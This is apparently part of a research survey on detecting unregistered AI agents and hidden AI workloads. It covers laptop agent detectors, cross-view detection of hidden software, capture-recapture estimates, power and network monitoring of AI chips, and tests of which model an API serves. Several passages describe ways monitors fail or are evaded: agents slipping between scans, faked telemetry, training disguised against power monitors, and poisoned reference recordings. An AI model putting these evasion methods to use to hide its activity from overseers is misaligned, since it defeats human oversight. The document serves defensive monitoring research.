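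Agents inside purchased software are even harder to list. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* points out that a supplier can add AI features, change models or introduce agents under an existing contract. The article reports that the law firm Polsinelli recommends cataloguing embedded AI and writing notice of changes and audit rights into contracts. Notice clauses help only if the supplier honours them, and a bank may struggle to detect a breach.

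Under both versions of the US guidance, banks should validate suppliers' models even when the code is secret, mainly by testing the models' results. This works reasonably well for a credit score, because the bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid. An agent that answers customers and updates their accounts produces no single number to compare with what later happens, so the bank would need to know that the agent was running and then check a sample of its actions against the account records.

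## An experiment in finding unregistered agents on company laptops

An employee can build an agent on a laptop without using a supplier's product or telling anyone who keeps an inventory. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI* (AI that staff use at work without approval), tested whether software on the laptop could find such an agent. Their tool, Agent Detector, examines Windows machines directly, whereas the auditors of the US federal inventories relied mostly on documents and interviews. They tested it on a single computer, mostly with agents they had written for the purpose, so the results show more about which kinds of evidence help find agents than about how many agents a company would find.

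### What a platform's registry can see

A company's first list of agents often comes from the platforms its staff use to build them. According to Microsoft's setup guidance, the company's central registry automatically adds any agent made in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building workplace agents. A Python script that calls OpenAI directly doesn't go through Copilot Studio, so the registry doesn't add it.

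Microsoft (2025) announced this registry in November 2025 for agents that have a Microsoft identity or that administrators chose to register, and promised to add shadow agents soon. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) released a preview that looks for shadow agents through its security and device-management software. Even agents with Microsoft identities can be missing from the registry. Microsoft warns that the registry may omit some older "blueprints", the templates from which a company creates identities for its agents.

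Other vendors sell products that merge several platforms' lists. Help Net Security's *Dataiku Agent Management reveals unmonitored AI agents* describes one that connects to agent platforms from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and others. This would help a company whose teams use six platforms, but a merged list still omits agents that no platform lists. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes searching the monitoring records that developers already collect about their AI software. That could find undeclared agents if their developers had switched monitoring on.

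Two discovery products may also get their data from the same source. Okta's *Discover and assess AI agents* lists the software that finds each category of agent. For agents running on laptops, that software comes from CrowdStrike, a security company with sensors on its customers' machines. An auditor who compared Okta's list of local agents with CrowdStrike's would mostly be comparing CrowdStrike's data with itself.

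### Six layers of evidence

Canale and Soulis divide the evidence an agent can leave on a laptop into six layers. The table compares Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a short Python script they wrote to imitate an agent. A shell is a program that carries out text commands.

| Layer | Examples of evidence | Claude Code | Home-made script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | program name, location, publisher's signature | recognised by its location | none beyond Python itself |
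| Activity | commands, and programs that it starts | ran two kinds of shell | ran a shell |
| Network | connections and the services they reach | connected to Anthropic | connected to Anthropic |
| Installation | installed programs and add-ons | add-on, package and launcher | none |
| Configuration | settings, and links to tools or models | settings and data folders | none |
| History | traces of earlier use | dated project history | none |

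The only traces the script left were a connection and a shell. Windows can record that Python ran, but Python runs many programs unrelated to AI. An inventory of installed software would therefore miss this agent, and so would a search for known products. Microsoft's Defender security software includes such a search, which Microsoft says looks for just over 20 named agents.

Agent Detector uses a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI services, most of them internet addresses. A scan lists the running programs and their connections, then tries to match each connection to an AI service. Some providers reserve a range of addresses for their models, so the address alone is enough for a match. For the others, the detector checks the DNS cache, a temporary record of the website names the laptop has looked up and the addresses it received. If a program is connected to an AI service and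 has also started a shell or a similar program, the detector reports a probable agent.

The scan also covers settings, installed software and traces of past use, which can reveal an agent that isn't running. It ignores web browsers, because companies can already monitor web traffic by other means. A scan takes about 0.15 seconds, and hourly scans use less than ten seconds of processor time a day, so processor use is a weak objection to this kind of second inventory.

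### Behavioural twins

Security software often catches unknown malware by its behaviour. Canale and Soulis argue that this approach fails for agents that have no product name, because an agent can have a "behavioural twin", which is the same program with the same commands and pattern of connections, but connecting to a service that isn't AI. One of their agents contacts Anthropic every five seconds and sends commands to a shell. Its twin contacts a public index of Python packages instead, which makes it an ordinary automation script.

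Two programs are twins if their observable behaviour is identical but they are different programs or contact different services. A detector that uses only behaviour must give both twins the same result. If one is an agent and the other is harmless, the detector either flags the harmless program or misses the agent.

Canale and Soulis admit that this is trivial. It matters only if ordinary programs often resemble agents, and on developers' laptops many do. For example, a package installer can download files over an encrypted connection while running shell commands.

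The argument doesn't rule out better behavioural detectors, because a real agent and a real automation script rarely behave identically. A model streams its answer in small pieces, and the agent's next command tends to follow the end of that stream. A detector might learn to recognise this timing. Canale and Soulis tested only two simple rules, so their experiment doesn't show how well a more sophisticated detector would do.

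Identity alone isn't enough either. A chat program and an agent may both connect to OpenAI, and the connection doesn't show which of them can run commands.

### The test on one workstation

Canale and Soulis wrote 12 synthetic agents in three programming languages. Most of them sent harmless commands to a shell and contacted a real AI service every few seconds with an invalid key, so the service refused each request and charged nothing. They also ran three AI components that were not agents, such as a program that queried a model but had no tools. The test also included nine ordinary workloads: three behavioural twins, five developers' tasks such as installing packages and building software, and a script that had fooled an earlier version of the detector.

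Each trial ran for 8 seconds before a 24-second observation period, in which Agent Detector scanned three times. The whole set was repeated five times, and a program counted as detected if the detector flagged it in most runs. The experiment compared Agent Detector with a list of known program names and two behavioural rules. The narrower rule flagged any script-running program, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The broader rule applied the same test to every program.

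In the results below, precision is the share of flagged programs that were agents, and recall is the share of the agents that the method found. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Agents found, of 12 | False alarms, of 9 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known names | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.00 (0.00–0.26) |
| Narrower rule | 9 | 4 | 0.69 (0.39–0.91) | 0.75 (0.43–0.95) |
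| Broader rule | 10 | 4 | 0.71 (0.42–0.92) | 0.83 (0.52–0.98) |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) |

Agent Detector also found all three components, which the authors scored separately.

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the package installation. They missed an agent that used a model on the laptop itself and another that controlled a web browser instead of a shell. The rules' precision depends heavily on the inclusion of the twins. Without them, each rule would have raised one false alarm, and precision would have been about 0.9. But on the same workstation, the broader rule also flagged two programs that weren't written to trigger it: a popular code editor and Explorer, the program behind the Windows desktop.

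Agent Detector found all 12 agents, but a result from so few agents is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, and its confidence intervals overlap with those of the behavioural rules. By the same method, no false alarms in nine workloads is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as about a third.

Canale and Soulis also give reasons why the result overstates their tool's performance. Two of the 12 detections occurred in only three of five runs. They had already corrected the detector after it failed on 5 of these 21 programs, so the results for those five show that the corrections worked, not how the detector would handle unfamiliar cases. Every scan took place within seconds of the agent starting, when the evidence was freshest.

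The researchers acknowledge that their scoring was also generous, because it counted any program the detector confidently linked to a model as a detected agent. The detector detected both a model in use and a shell for 10 of the 12 agents. When they repeated the test with administrator rights, which allow a scan to read more of the machine, the detector found 11 of the 12 under the original scoring.

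One correction concerns an earlier version of the tool, which missed all four agents whose providers shared servers with other websites. The researchers first attributed this to a lack of administrator rights, as stated in the tool's own reports, but the gap remained when they ran the tool as administrator. The detector was actually searching the DNS cache in the wrong way. It helps when a tool reports its own gaps, but auditors still need to test the explanation.

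### When a scan comes too late

Most of the synthetic agents kept their connections and shells open, which made them easy to detect. Canale and Soulis therefore ran a separate test with an agent that called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. They scanned 40 times at random intervals over about seven minutes, and the detector found the agent in 15 scans (38%, 95% confidence interval 23% to 54%). It detected the connection and a shell at the same moment in only four scans.

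In normal use, the detector scans once an hour. If each scan had an independent 38% chance of finding such an agent while it was working, the detector would catch it about 98% of the time over an eight-hour day, but only about 6% of the time if it worked for a single ten-minute stretch. The scans may not be independent, though. In the main test, the detector missed this agent in all five administrator runs because the scans and the agent's calls both followed regular schedules, and the scans kept falling between calls.

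The DNS cache causes another timing problem. Many AI providers use a content-delivery network, whose servers also carry unrelated websites, so a server's address doesn't identify the provider. The detector therefore needs the name from the cache, but that entry soon expires, and an agent that keeps its connection open may not look the name up again.

Canale and Soulis ran three six-minute tests with agents connected to each of four such providers. All 12 connections stayed open to the end, but the detector could not identify any of them after 295 seconds. It could identify the OpenAI connection for 55 seconds in one test, 10 seconds in another and not at all in the third. An hourly scan will usually miss an agent that holds a connection like this open for an hour. Connections to Anthropic don't have this problem, because Anthropic publishes a range of addresses reserved for its service. How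 long an agent stays visible therefore depends partly on its provider's network setup, which has little to do with how risky the agent is.

Software that records every lookup and every new program as it happens would catch many of the agents that start and stop between scans. Canale and Soulis recommend it as a complement but did not test it, and it would collect much more data about employees.

The detector also misses agents that run for a few seconds between scans, agents that reach a model through a service that neither the catalogue nor the laptop's settings identify, and agents inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on the laptop). Agents that run entirely in the cloud leave nothing on the laptop to find. The current version covers only Windows machines that the company manages.

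### Who controls the detector

Companies install Agent Detector through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing employees' devices. The program runs with the operating system's privileges and writes its results to the Windows event log, and a company can copy them from there to a central security log. An ordinary employee can't change the program. This is reasonable protection against the people Canale and Soulis mainly have in mind, who build or install agents to get work done and don't try to hide them.

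The detector is less independent of the IT department. Whoever administers Intune can update it, change its catalogue or remove it. If the same people run the company's official agents, the detector isn't technically independent. A different team could reduce this risk by keeping its own copy of the central log, which would at least preserve what the detector reported before anyone changed it.

Canale and Soulis explicitly exclude deliberate hiding by someone with administrator rights on the laptop. They advise removing those rights from employees and raising an alert if a machine sends no scan summary for more than a day. The alert is valuable because a list of findings alone would look the same for a clean laptop and one with a disabled detector.

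The detector also marks tools and services as approved, not individual agents. If a company approves a provider's service, a home-made script that uses it could be marked approved even though no registry lists the script, so an auditor would still have to run the completeness test.

To check the detector on real software, the authors wrote a separate script that listed the AI tools on the workstation. The two agreed on all nine tools compared, including one that both correctly reported as absent. In an earlier round, the comparison had exposed an error in the detector, which reported traces of a tool that wasn't installed, because another product had started using the same folder. The script was thus useful for checking the detector's logic, but it read the same kinds of sources, such as installed packages and running programs, and covered only tools the authors expected to find. Both would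 miss an agent that left no trace in those sources. A provider's bill would have been a more independent check, though it would take a further step to estimate what all the sources miss.

### 18,000 agents and 300 approvals

Security vendors report far larger numbers from real companies. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that a large American customer of CrowdStrike switched on agent discovery in August 2026 and found 18,000 active agents, when it had approved 300. CrowdStrike's president gave these figures, without naming the customer, in a speech introducing CrowdStrike's new product for securing agents.

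The gap may be much smaller than it appears, depending on what was counted. In a blog post about the product, CrowdStrike (2026) says customers can approve "agent types". If the 300 approvals were for types and the 18,000 were individual installations, every installation could have been approved. A company with 6,000 engineers who each used three approved tools would have 18,000 agents and three approvals. If the 300 were individual agents, the other 17,700 would be unapproved. CrowdStrike would not tell Columbus how many of the 17,700 were shadow AI.

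Microsoft defines its unit more clearly. Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so someone running Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop has one agent, while the same person using it on two laptops has two.

The choice of unit can change a total enormously. In March, CrowdStrike (2026) reported more than 1,800 distinct AI applications on its customers' devices but nearly 160 million "instances" of them, or roughly 89,000 per application. According to Columbus, the company has also told investors that there are about 90 agents per employee, a figure it attributed to outside research it did not identify. At that ratio, a company with 18,000 agents would have 200 employees, but a Fortune 500 company such as this customer would normally have far more. The 18,000 and 90-per-employee figures probably count different things, or cover different places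 where agents run.

"Active" is ambiguous too. Canale and Soulis found that two AI applications on their own workstation ran background services even when nobody was using the applications. CrowdStrike (2026) says its inventory covers "every running and dormant agent", but "dormant" could describe an agent waiting for its next scheduled run or a program that somebody installed and forgot.

Survey figures have similar problems. IBM Institute for Business Value's *AI in motion* (2026) found that 18% of organisations kept a complete inventory of their AI and 27% knew where their AI was in use. The institute and the Dubai Future Foundation surveyed 1,006 senior executives in late 2025 and early 2026. The report's summary calls the inventories "complete", but its main text calls them "current". The two words differ in meaning, since a complete list can be out of date a month later. Help Net Security's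 article on the Dataiku product combines them into "complete, current", which is stricter than either word alone.

The executives were also reporting on their own organisations, and some may have called their inventories complete without knowing that agents were missing, so the true share could be lower than 18%. IBM sells software and advice for managing AI, and CrowdStrike and Dataiku sell tools for finding agents, so all three benefit if customers think their inventories are poor. As with the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, their figures are better evidence that a gap exists than of its size.

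Canale and Soulis propose a study that would give a better estimate. After informing and consulting staff, a company would run the detector silently on a group of laptops for a few weeks and report only totals for each tool. The resulting count would have a stated unit, but it would still omit agents that the detector can't see.

### Whether the number keeps growing

Canale and Soulis expect unapproved software to multiply because agents can create more of it, including scripts, automations and further agents. They call these products artefacts. In their model, growth becomes exponential when

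share of artefacts that are agentic × new artefacts each of those creates per month > share of all artefacts retired per month

Suppose that a fifth of a company's unapproved artefacts are agentic, each of these creates one new artefact every two months, and the company retires 5% of the total each month:

0.2 × 0.5 = 10% created, minus 5% retired = 5% net growth a month

At that rate the total would double in about 14 months, even if employees and their own agents added nothing. Retiring 15% a month would stop the exponential growth, but in the paper's example the total would still settle at ten artefacts per employee, ten times the level without agents. Detection matters in this model because a company can't deliberately retire artefacts it hasn't found.

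The numbers are only illustrative. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how often such artefacts create others without a person involved, and they don't claim that any company has passed the threshold. The model also ignores limits such as computing budgets and the supply of useful tasks. It is a good reason to measure how often artefacts create others, though it isn't yet enough to predict explosive growth in their number.

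### The employees' objection

Software that inspects every laptop once an hour is a form of workplace surveillance, even if its purpose is to find agents. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this and say they have limited what the detector collects. It doesn't read prompts, conversations or the contents of employees' documents. It records that an access key exists but not the key itself, and keeps the name of a service instead of the full web address.

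When the detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a notice that names the tool and links to the company's AI policy, and the employee must acknowledge it. The paper contrasts this with Microsoft's guidance for its own discovery tool, under which scans run silently. It argues that a notice gives well-meaning employees a chance to comply, and that blocking agents outright would push people towards personal devices. But the notice returns after every scan that still finds the agent, and the paper concedes that hourly interruptions may tire people. An acknowledgement also doesn't prove that the employee read the notice, since another program running under the employee's account could record one.

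The notice does not amount to consent either. Canale and Soulis point out that employees are rarely free to refuse their employer, so under European data protection law a private company would normally have to rely instead on its legitimate interest in securing its systems. They advise companies to assume that a formal assessment of the effects on privacy is needed. In France, employers must tell staff about such monitoring in advance, and those with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council.

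These measures don't fully answer the objection. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that hourly findings about a named user add up to a timeline of when that person works with an agent, even if each finding contains only a tool, a machine and a time. A manager could use the timeline to judge someone's working hours, which is unrelated to checking an inventory. Canale and Soulis therefore want companies to decide, before deploying the detector, how long to keep the records and who may search them. A company could also delete the hourly findings and keep only the first and last dates on which each tool appeared. Those dates would usually be enough to check whether an agent was missing from the inventory, and Microsoft's inventory shows similar dates for each agent.

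## Comparing two separately made lists to find hidden software

Canale and Soulis designed their laptop detector for employees who don't try to hide their agents. Software that hides itself can alter the list a person would use to find it. Microsoft Research worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. *Strider GhostBuster* (Wang, Vo and colleagues, 2004), which describes a tool of the same name, introduced the idea of using a program's hiding to detect it, and a larger set of tests followed a year later.

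### Listing from inside and outside

A program that lists files or running programs usually requests the list from the operating system. The list comes back through several layers of software, and malware can insert code into one of those layers to delete its own name from the list. Wang, Beck and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster*, call programs that do this "ghostware".

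GhostBuster works in four steps:

1. Inside the running system, it requests the ordinary lists of files, processes (running programs) and settings that make programs start automatically. Windows keeps these settings in a database called the Registry.
2. Still inside, it builds the same lists again from lower-level records, such as the disk's master index of files.
3. It compares the two. Anything that appears only in the low-level list is probably hiding.
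4. For a stronger check, the user restarts the computer from a CD that holds a clean copy of Windows. GhostBuster then lists what is on the disk and compares this with the list from step 1.

Processes disappear when a computer restarts, so the researchers deliberately crashed Windows to make it save part of its memory to a file. They then read the processes from that file.

The first three steps need no restart, so an IT department can run them every day on thousands of machines. But they rely on the infected operating system, and ghostware with enough privileges can interfere with the low-level scan too. After a restart from the CD, the ghostware is still on the disk but isn't running, so it can't remove itself from the list. The crash file offers less protection, because ghostware could intercept the crash and erase its traces before Windows saves the file. Wang and colleagues would have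 preferred a hardware card that reads memory without involving the operating system.

A second inventory of AI agents has the same weakness if it is just another export from the management system.

### Results on 12 programs

GhostBuster detected all 12 ghostware programs that Wang and colleagues collected, including malware, a keystroke logger and four commercial products for hiding files. Its running times on eight ordinary machines are listed below.

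| What it looked for | Programs that hid it | Time for the inside scans | False alarms inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 10 | 30 seconds to 7 minutes on seven machines, 38 minutes on the eighth | none |
| Automatic-start settings | 6 | 18 to 63 seconds | 1, from corrupted data |
| Processes and the code they load | 5 | 1 to 5 seconds | none |

Starting from the CD added 1.5 to 3 minutes, and saving memory through a crash added 15 to 45 seconds. The outside file scan also raised more false alarms, because Windows and other programs kept writing files during the restart. Seven of the eight machines had at most two false alarms each, and the other had seven, which fell to two when the researchers switched off one background service.

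They avoided this problem in a test on a virtual machine. They listed its files from inside, turned it off and then read its virtual disk from the host, the physical computer it ran on. Both lists described exactly the same disk, so the comparison revealed all the hidden files with no false alarms.

GhostBuster detected all 12 programs, but this result is less impressive because the researchers had chosen programs that hide in the way it looks for. Still, the programs used a wide variety of techniques, and a single comparison worked on all of them. A detector that looks for particular hiding techniques would miss new ones and could flag legitimate software that uses the same techniques for other purposes.

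GhostBuster also raises fewer false alarms than tools that compare a machine with its earlier state. Those tools can catch malware that doesn't hide, but they flag every legitimate update. Legitimate programs rarely hide, so a difference between two lists made at about the same time is more suspicious.

GhostBuster misses anything that runs openly. A home-made agent that nobody registered would be on both the inside and outside lists, so comparing them would not reveal it. An auditor therefore also needs to compare the outside list with the registry. Together, the two comparisons reveal an unregistered agent on that machine whether or not it hides from the inside list. Wang and colleagues demonstrated a similar combination of checks with an antivirus scanner. The scanner had the signature of a program called Hacker Defender but could not find the program because it was hiding. When the researchers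 ran GhostBuster's code inside the scanner, the hidden entries appeared.

Both comparisons still fail if the outside list is incomplete. GhostBuster did not cover code stored in a computer's startup chip or on damaged parts of the disk, or code inserted into a legitimate process.

### Reading a virtual machine's memory from its host

Restarting a server to inspect it is often impractical. If the server is a virtual machine, the hypervisor (the software on the host that runs virtual machines) can read its memory while it runs. Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed this in 2003, according to *RealmEye* (2026), a paper on inspecting virtual machines. A later system, VMwatcher, looked for hidden malware by comparing the view from inside a virtual machine with the view from its host, much as GhostBuster does.

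Memory is hard to interpret from the host because it is a long string of numbers. The operating system inside the virtual machine tracks which numbers describe a process and which belong to a photograph, but the host doesn't. Researchers call this the semantic gap. As *Virtualization Technologies and Cloud Security* (2018) points out, the host's software needs detailed knowledge of the operating system and programs inside. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) describes how existing methods rely on handwritten rules and manual analysis, and tries machine learning instead, starting with the memory of a remote-login program.

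FU, one of the programs used to test GhostBuster, shows that a scan can read memory correctly and still miss a running process. FU removed a process from Windows' list of active processes, but the process kept running because Windows doesn't use that list to decide what to run. GhostBuster found the hidden process only after the researchers made it read a different record in memory. Moving the scan to the host would not have helped if it had still read the list of active processes.

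Finding an AI agent this way requires a further step, because the list of processes might show only Python, as with Canale and Soulis's home-made script. The auditor would then need to work out from the process's memory or connections whether it was using a model. That memory may also contain prompts and access keys, which an inventory doesn't need.

The method also depends on a trustworthy host, and the team that runs the agents may administer the hypervisor too. Some newer virtual machines, called confidential virtual machines, are designed to hide their memory from the host, so *RealmEye* concludes that the traditional method no longer works for them. An auditor might have to rely on hardware-signed measurements of the software those machines loaded.

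### Estimating what both lists miss

Two lists can also give an estimate of how many agents are on neither. Suppose a company's registry contains 300 agents, a network sensor sees 400, and 240 are on both lists. The sensor has found 240 of the 300 registered agents, or 80%. If it is equally good at finding unregistered ones, its 400 agents are 80% of the total, so the total is 500:

estimated total = agents in the registry × agents the sensor saw ÷ agents on both lists

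The two lists together contain 460 different agents (300 + 400 − 240), which leaves about 40 on neither. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of wild animal populations. They mark some animals, release them, and check how many of the animals they catch later are marked.

The estimate depends on the two lists being independent, meaning that the sensor is equally likely to detect an agent whether or not the agent is in the registry. The entries must also be real and correctly matched. The table shows what happens when one of these conditions fails at a company with 500 agents, or when the company has 200 more agents that cannot appear on either list.

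| Situation | Registry | Sensor | Both | Estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 300 | 400 | 240 | 500 | 500 |
| 200 more agents are hidden from both | 300 | 400 | 240 | 500 | 700 |
| Staff first copy 100 of the sensor's finds into the registry | 400 | 400 | 340 | 471 | 500 |
| The registry has 30 extra entries for agents that no longer run | 330 | 400 | 240 | 550 | 500 |
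| 40 agents have different names on the two lists | 300 | 400 | 200 | 600 | 500 |

The 200 hidden agents are the most serious problem, because they change none of the three numbers in the formula. The usual 95% range for the first estimate, about 482 to 518, covers only chance variation, so it would be just as narrow if the true total were 700.

A milder version of the problem is probably common. Developers who register their agents may also be more likely to run them on company machines, where the sensor can detect them. If so, the two lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. An auditor can reduce this error by making a separate estimate for each department or type of machine, but no calculation can account for agents that could not have appeared on either list.

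The formula also needs the number of agents that appear on both lists. Nobody has published that number for CrowdStrike's count of 18,000 agents and 300 approvals, so we can't make an estimate from those figures.

### How the US census uses the same estimate

The US Census Bureau has used this method to check its population counts since 1980, according to its *Post-Enumeration Surveys*. After each census, it surveys a sample of areas again, matches the people it finds to their census records, and estimates how many people the census missed. Computers do some of the matching and clerks do the rest (Mulry and Mule, *Advances in the Use of Capture-Recapture Methodology*).

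The U.S. Census Bureau's *Similarities and Differences Between the 2020 Demographic Analysis and Post-Enumeration Survey* explains that the Bureau lists addresses, interviews people and matches records for the survey independently of the census, after the census has finished collecting data. Reusing the census's address list would be cheaper, but any house missing from that list would then be missing from both counts.

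In 2020, survey staff made their own list of 532,000 homes in 10,000 small areas and chose 168,000 addresses from it. The Bureau also drew a sample of census records from the same areas, to find people the census had counted twice or by mistake. Without this second sample, false census records would inflate the estimate, as the 30 extra registry entries do in the table. Where records disagreed, staff visited again to find out why. These details come from *The Census Bureau Should Address Challenges from the 2020 Post-Enumeration Survey* (2025), an audit by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the U.S. Department of Commerce, which contains the Bureau.

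The survey found no statistically significant error in the national total, but it found errors in 14 states, undercounts of Black and Hispanic people, and overcounts of Asian and non-Hispanic white people. Matching totals can hide errors in an AI inventory too.

Using separate staff and address lists doesn't guarantee that the census and the survey are independent, since someone who avoids census workers may also avoid survey workers. In a presentation on the survey, the U.S. Census Bureau says its estimate can account for people missing from each count only if the two counts are independent, and that it makes a further adjustment to reduce the effect of any dependence. The Bureau also compares the census with a separate population estimate based partly on birth and death records and Medicare enrolment. The survey leaves out college dormitories, nursing homes and remote parts of Alaska, so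 its estimate doesn't apply to people there.

The Office of Inspector General accepted the survey's methods but questioned the validity of its results. The response rate had fallen from 96.6% in 2010 to 83.2%, partly because of the pandemic. Staff had finished some quality checks late and had checked the clerks' matching in fewer areas than planned. The auditors couldn't test some of the follow-up work because the Bureau had destroyed the records on its normal schedule. The Bureau disputed the conclusions but agreed that it could improve future surveys, according to The Census Project's *Inspector General Questions Validity of 2020 Census Post-Enumeration Survey* (2025).

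A company could copy the Bureau's main precautions fairly cheaply. The people making the second list of agents should not see the registry until they have finished, and the company should keep both original lists until an outside auditor has checked how they were matched.

### Inspecting machines at random

A company can also inspect a random sample of its machines. Suppose 1% of the machines in a large fleet run an agent that isn't in the registry. The chance that 300 randomly chosen machines all lack such an agent is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspecting 300 machines gives the company about a 95% chance of finding at least one unlisted agent.

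The sample size an auditor needs depends on the share of affected machines and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. A sample of 300 works about as well for 200,000 machines as for 20,000. If 0.1% of machines are affected, the auditor needs about 3,000 inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random inspection can therefore find a common practice but will probably miss a single agent. If one machine in 20,000 is affected, 300 inspections have a 1.5% chance of including it.

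These figures all assume that inspecting an affected machine always finds the agent. If each such inspection has a 50% chance of finding it, the 95% chance of detection falls to about 78%. If the agent can always remove itself from the list the inspector reads, the chance is zero however many machines the inspector visits. An inspector looking for deliberate hiding should therefore use an outside scan like GhostBuster's. The sample also has to come from a complete list of machines, and the people and agents under inspection must not be able to predict which machines will be chosen.

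### Power, network and chip records

Since 2025, researchers have proposed and tested similar comparisons for the chips that run AI. Most of this work is intended for international agreements under which a country or company would declare its AI work and an inspector would look for anything undeclared. The comparisons are usually meant to detect hidden training (creating or changing a model) on chips that are supposed to be answering users' requests.

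Nvidia's AI chips have built-in counters for power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of these counters once a second on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but this fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases, including training they had disguised. They assumed that the operator could not tamper with the counters. But the operator's own software reads the counters, and Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that it could invent the readings or replay old ones. Without protected hardware, the counters have the same weakness as GhostBuster's inside scans.

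Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a sensor around a chip's power cable. Using five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, ordinary model use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. They then tried four ways of disguising training, testing each on a classifier trained on the other three. Three of the disguises were detected at least 99% of the time. The fourth, which mixed small updates to a model with ordinary requests, was detected 48% to 88% of the time. A rule that looked for the brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

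Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested a check closer to comparing two lists. An inspector would record a chip's power use during approved work and later look for departures from that recording. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of this on one chip. The monitor learned only from the declared work, answering requests and sitting idle. It detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among the requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

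The monitor's accuracy depended on its reference recordings. When Kimpson left all idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm during almost all idle time, so an inspector would have noticed the mistake. Other mistakes were much harder to notice. The monitor uses one set of recordings to learn what declared work looks like and another to decide how unusual a signal must be to trigger an alarm. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to roughly 28 minutes of recordings in the second set, the monitor missed all of the best-disguised training but raised no extra alarms on declared work. It still caught undisguised training, so it would have appeared to work in a test that used only undisguised training.

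Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. The experiment used a small model on one chip, and the hidden training did not adapt to the monitor, so a determined operator might hide training more successfully.

Measuring the power use of a whole data centre would require fewer sensors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the rhythm of large training runs, which alternate between calculation and communication about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise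 also required roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model.

Power draw is much less useful for measuring how much hidden work a chip has done, because the energy a calculation uses depends on the data and the number format. An operator can run the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for something else. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used this method to hide work equal to 41% of a chip's declared capacity without increasing its total energy use. They calculated that the true limit could be as high as 116%, since hidden work can use a faster number format. Extra checks and assumptions could reduce this to 5.9%, but one of them requires knowing the chip's clock speed, which no outside inspector can yet measure reliably.

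These methods would find an unregistered agent only if it made the chips do an unusual kind of work. An agent that sends requests to an approved model creates more of the kind of work the operator has already declared, and a power sensor can't show who sent the requests. Network records are a more promising way to find such an agent. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe placing taps on the connections between servers and checking the recorded data against the declared code. Taps further from the chips are easier to install but capture less.

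*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that takes a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would keep the original data, and an inspector could later demand randomly chosen pieces and check them against the fingerprints. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The device is still a design, though the researchers think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Operators would find it hard to send the results of undeclared work out of the data centre unnoticed, but the device would not directly detect work whose results stayed inside.

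## Tests of which model an API is serving

An organisation that rents a model through an API (a network interface to someone else's computer) can't put a sensor on the machine's power cable, because it has no access to the machine. Its software sends a request naming a model and gets text back, but the organisation cannot prove from the text which model wrote it.

A supplier can cut its costs in many ways without changing the model's name. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists several, which include using a smaller model when servers are busy, lowering the limit on the model's reasoning and reusing a stored answer to a similar request. A supplier can also quantise a model, which means compressing it by storing its numbers less precisely. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a supplier may switch models because the requested one is overloaded, rather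 than to save money. A supplier can also update a model under its old name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) includes among the possible changes further training and a new system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

The customer's inventory won't reveal any of this, because its entry for the model usually repeats the name in the customer's settings, which is the supplier's label. A bill can reveal an unregistered agent, but it is poor evidence of which model the agent used, because the supplier writes the bill and uses the same label.

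### Asking the model

The easiest check is to ask the model what it is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 320 attempts at this on four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models gave the right family name 314 times, gave the wrong one four times and refused twice. None gave its exact name. Older models that didn't reason before answering gave less certain answers about their identity.

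An inventory needs more than the model's family, because the most likely substitutes include smaller or compressed versions from the same family. Asking for the model's name gets the answer "Llama" from both the original Llama and a compressed version. When Cai and colleagues asked open models about their size or compression, fewer than 5% of the answers were right.

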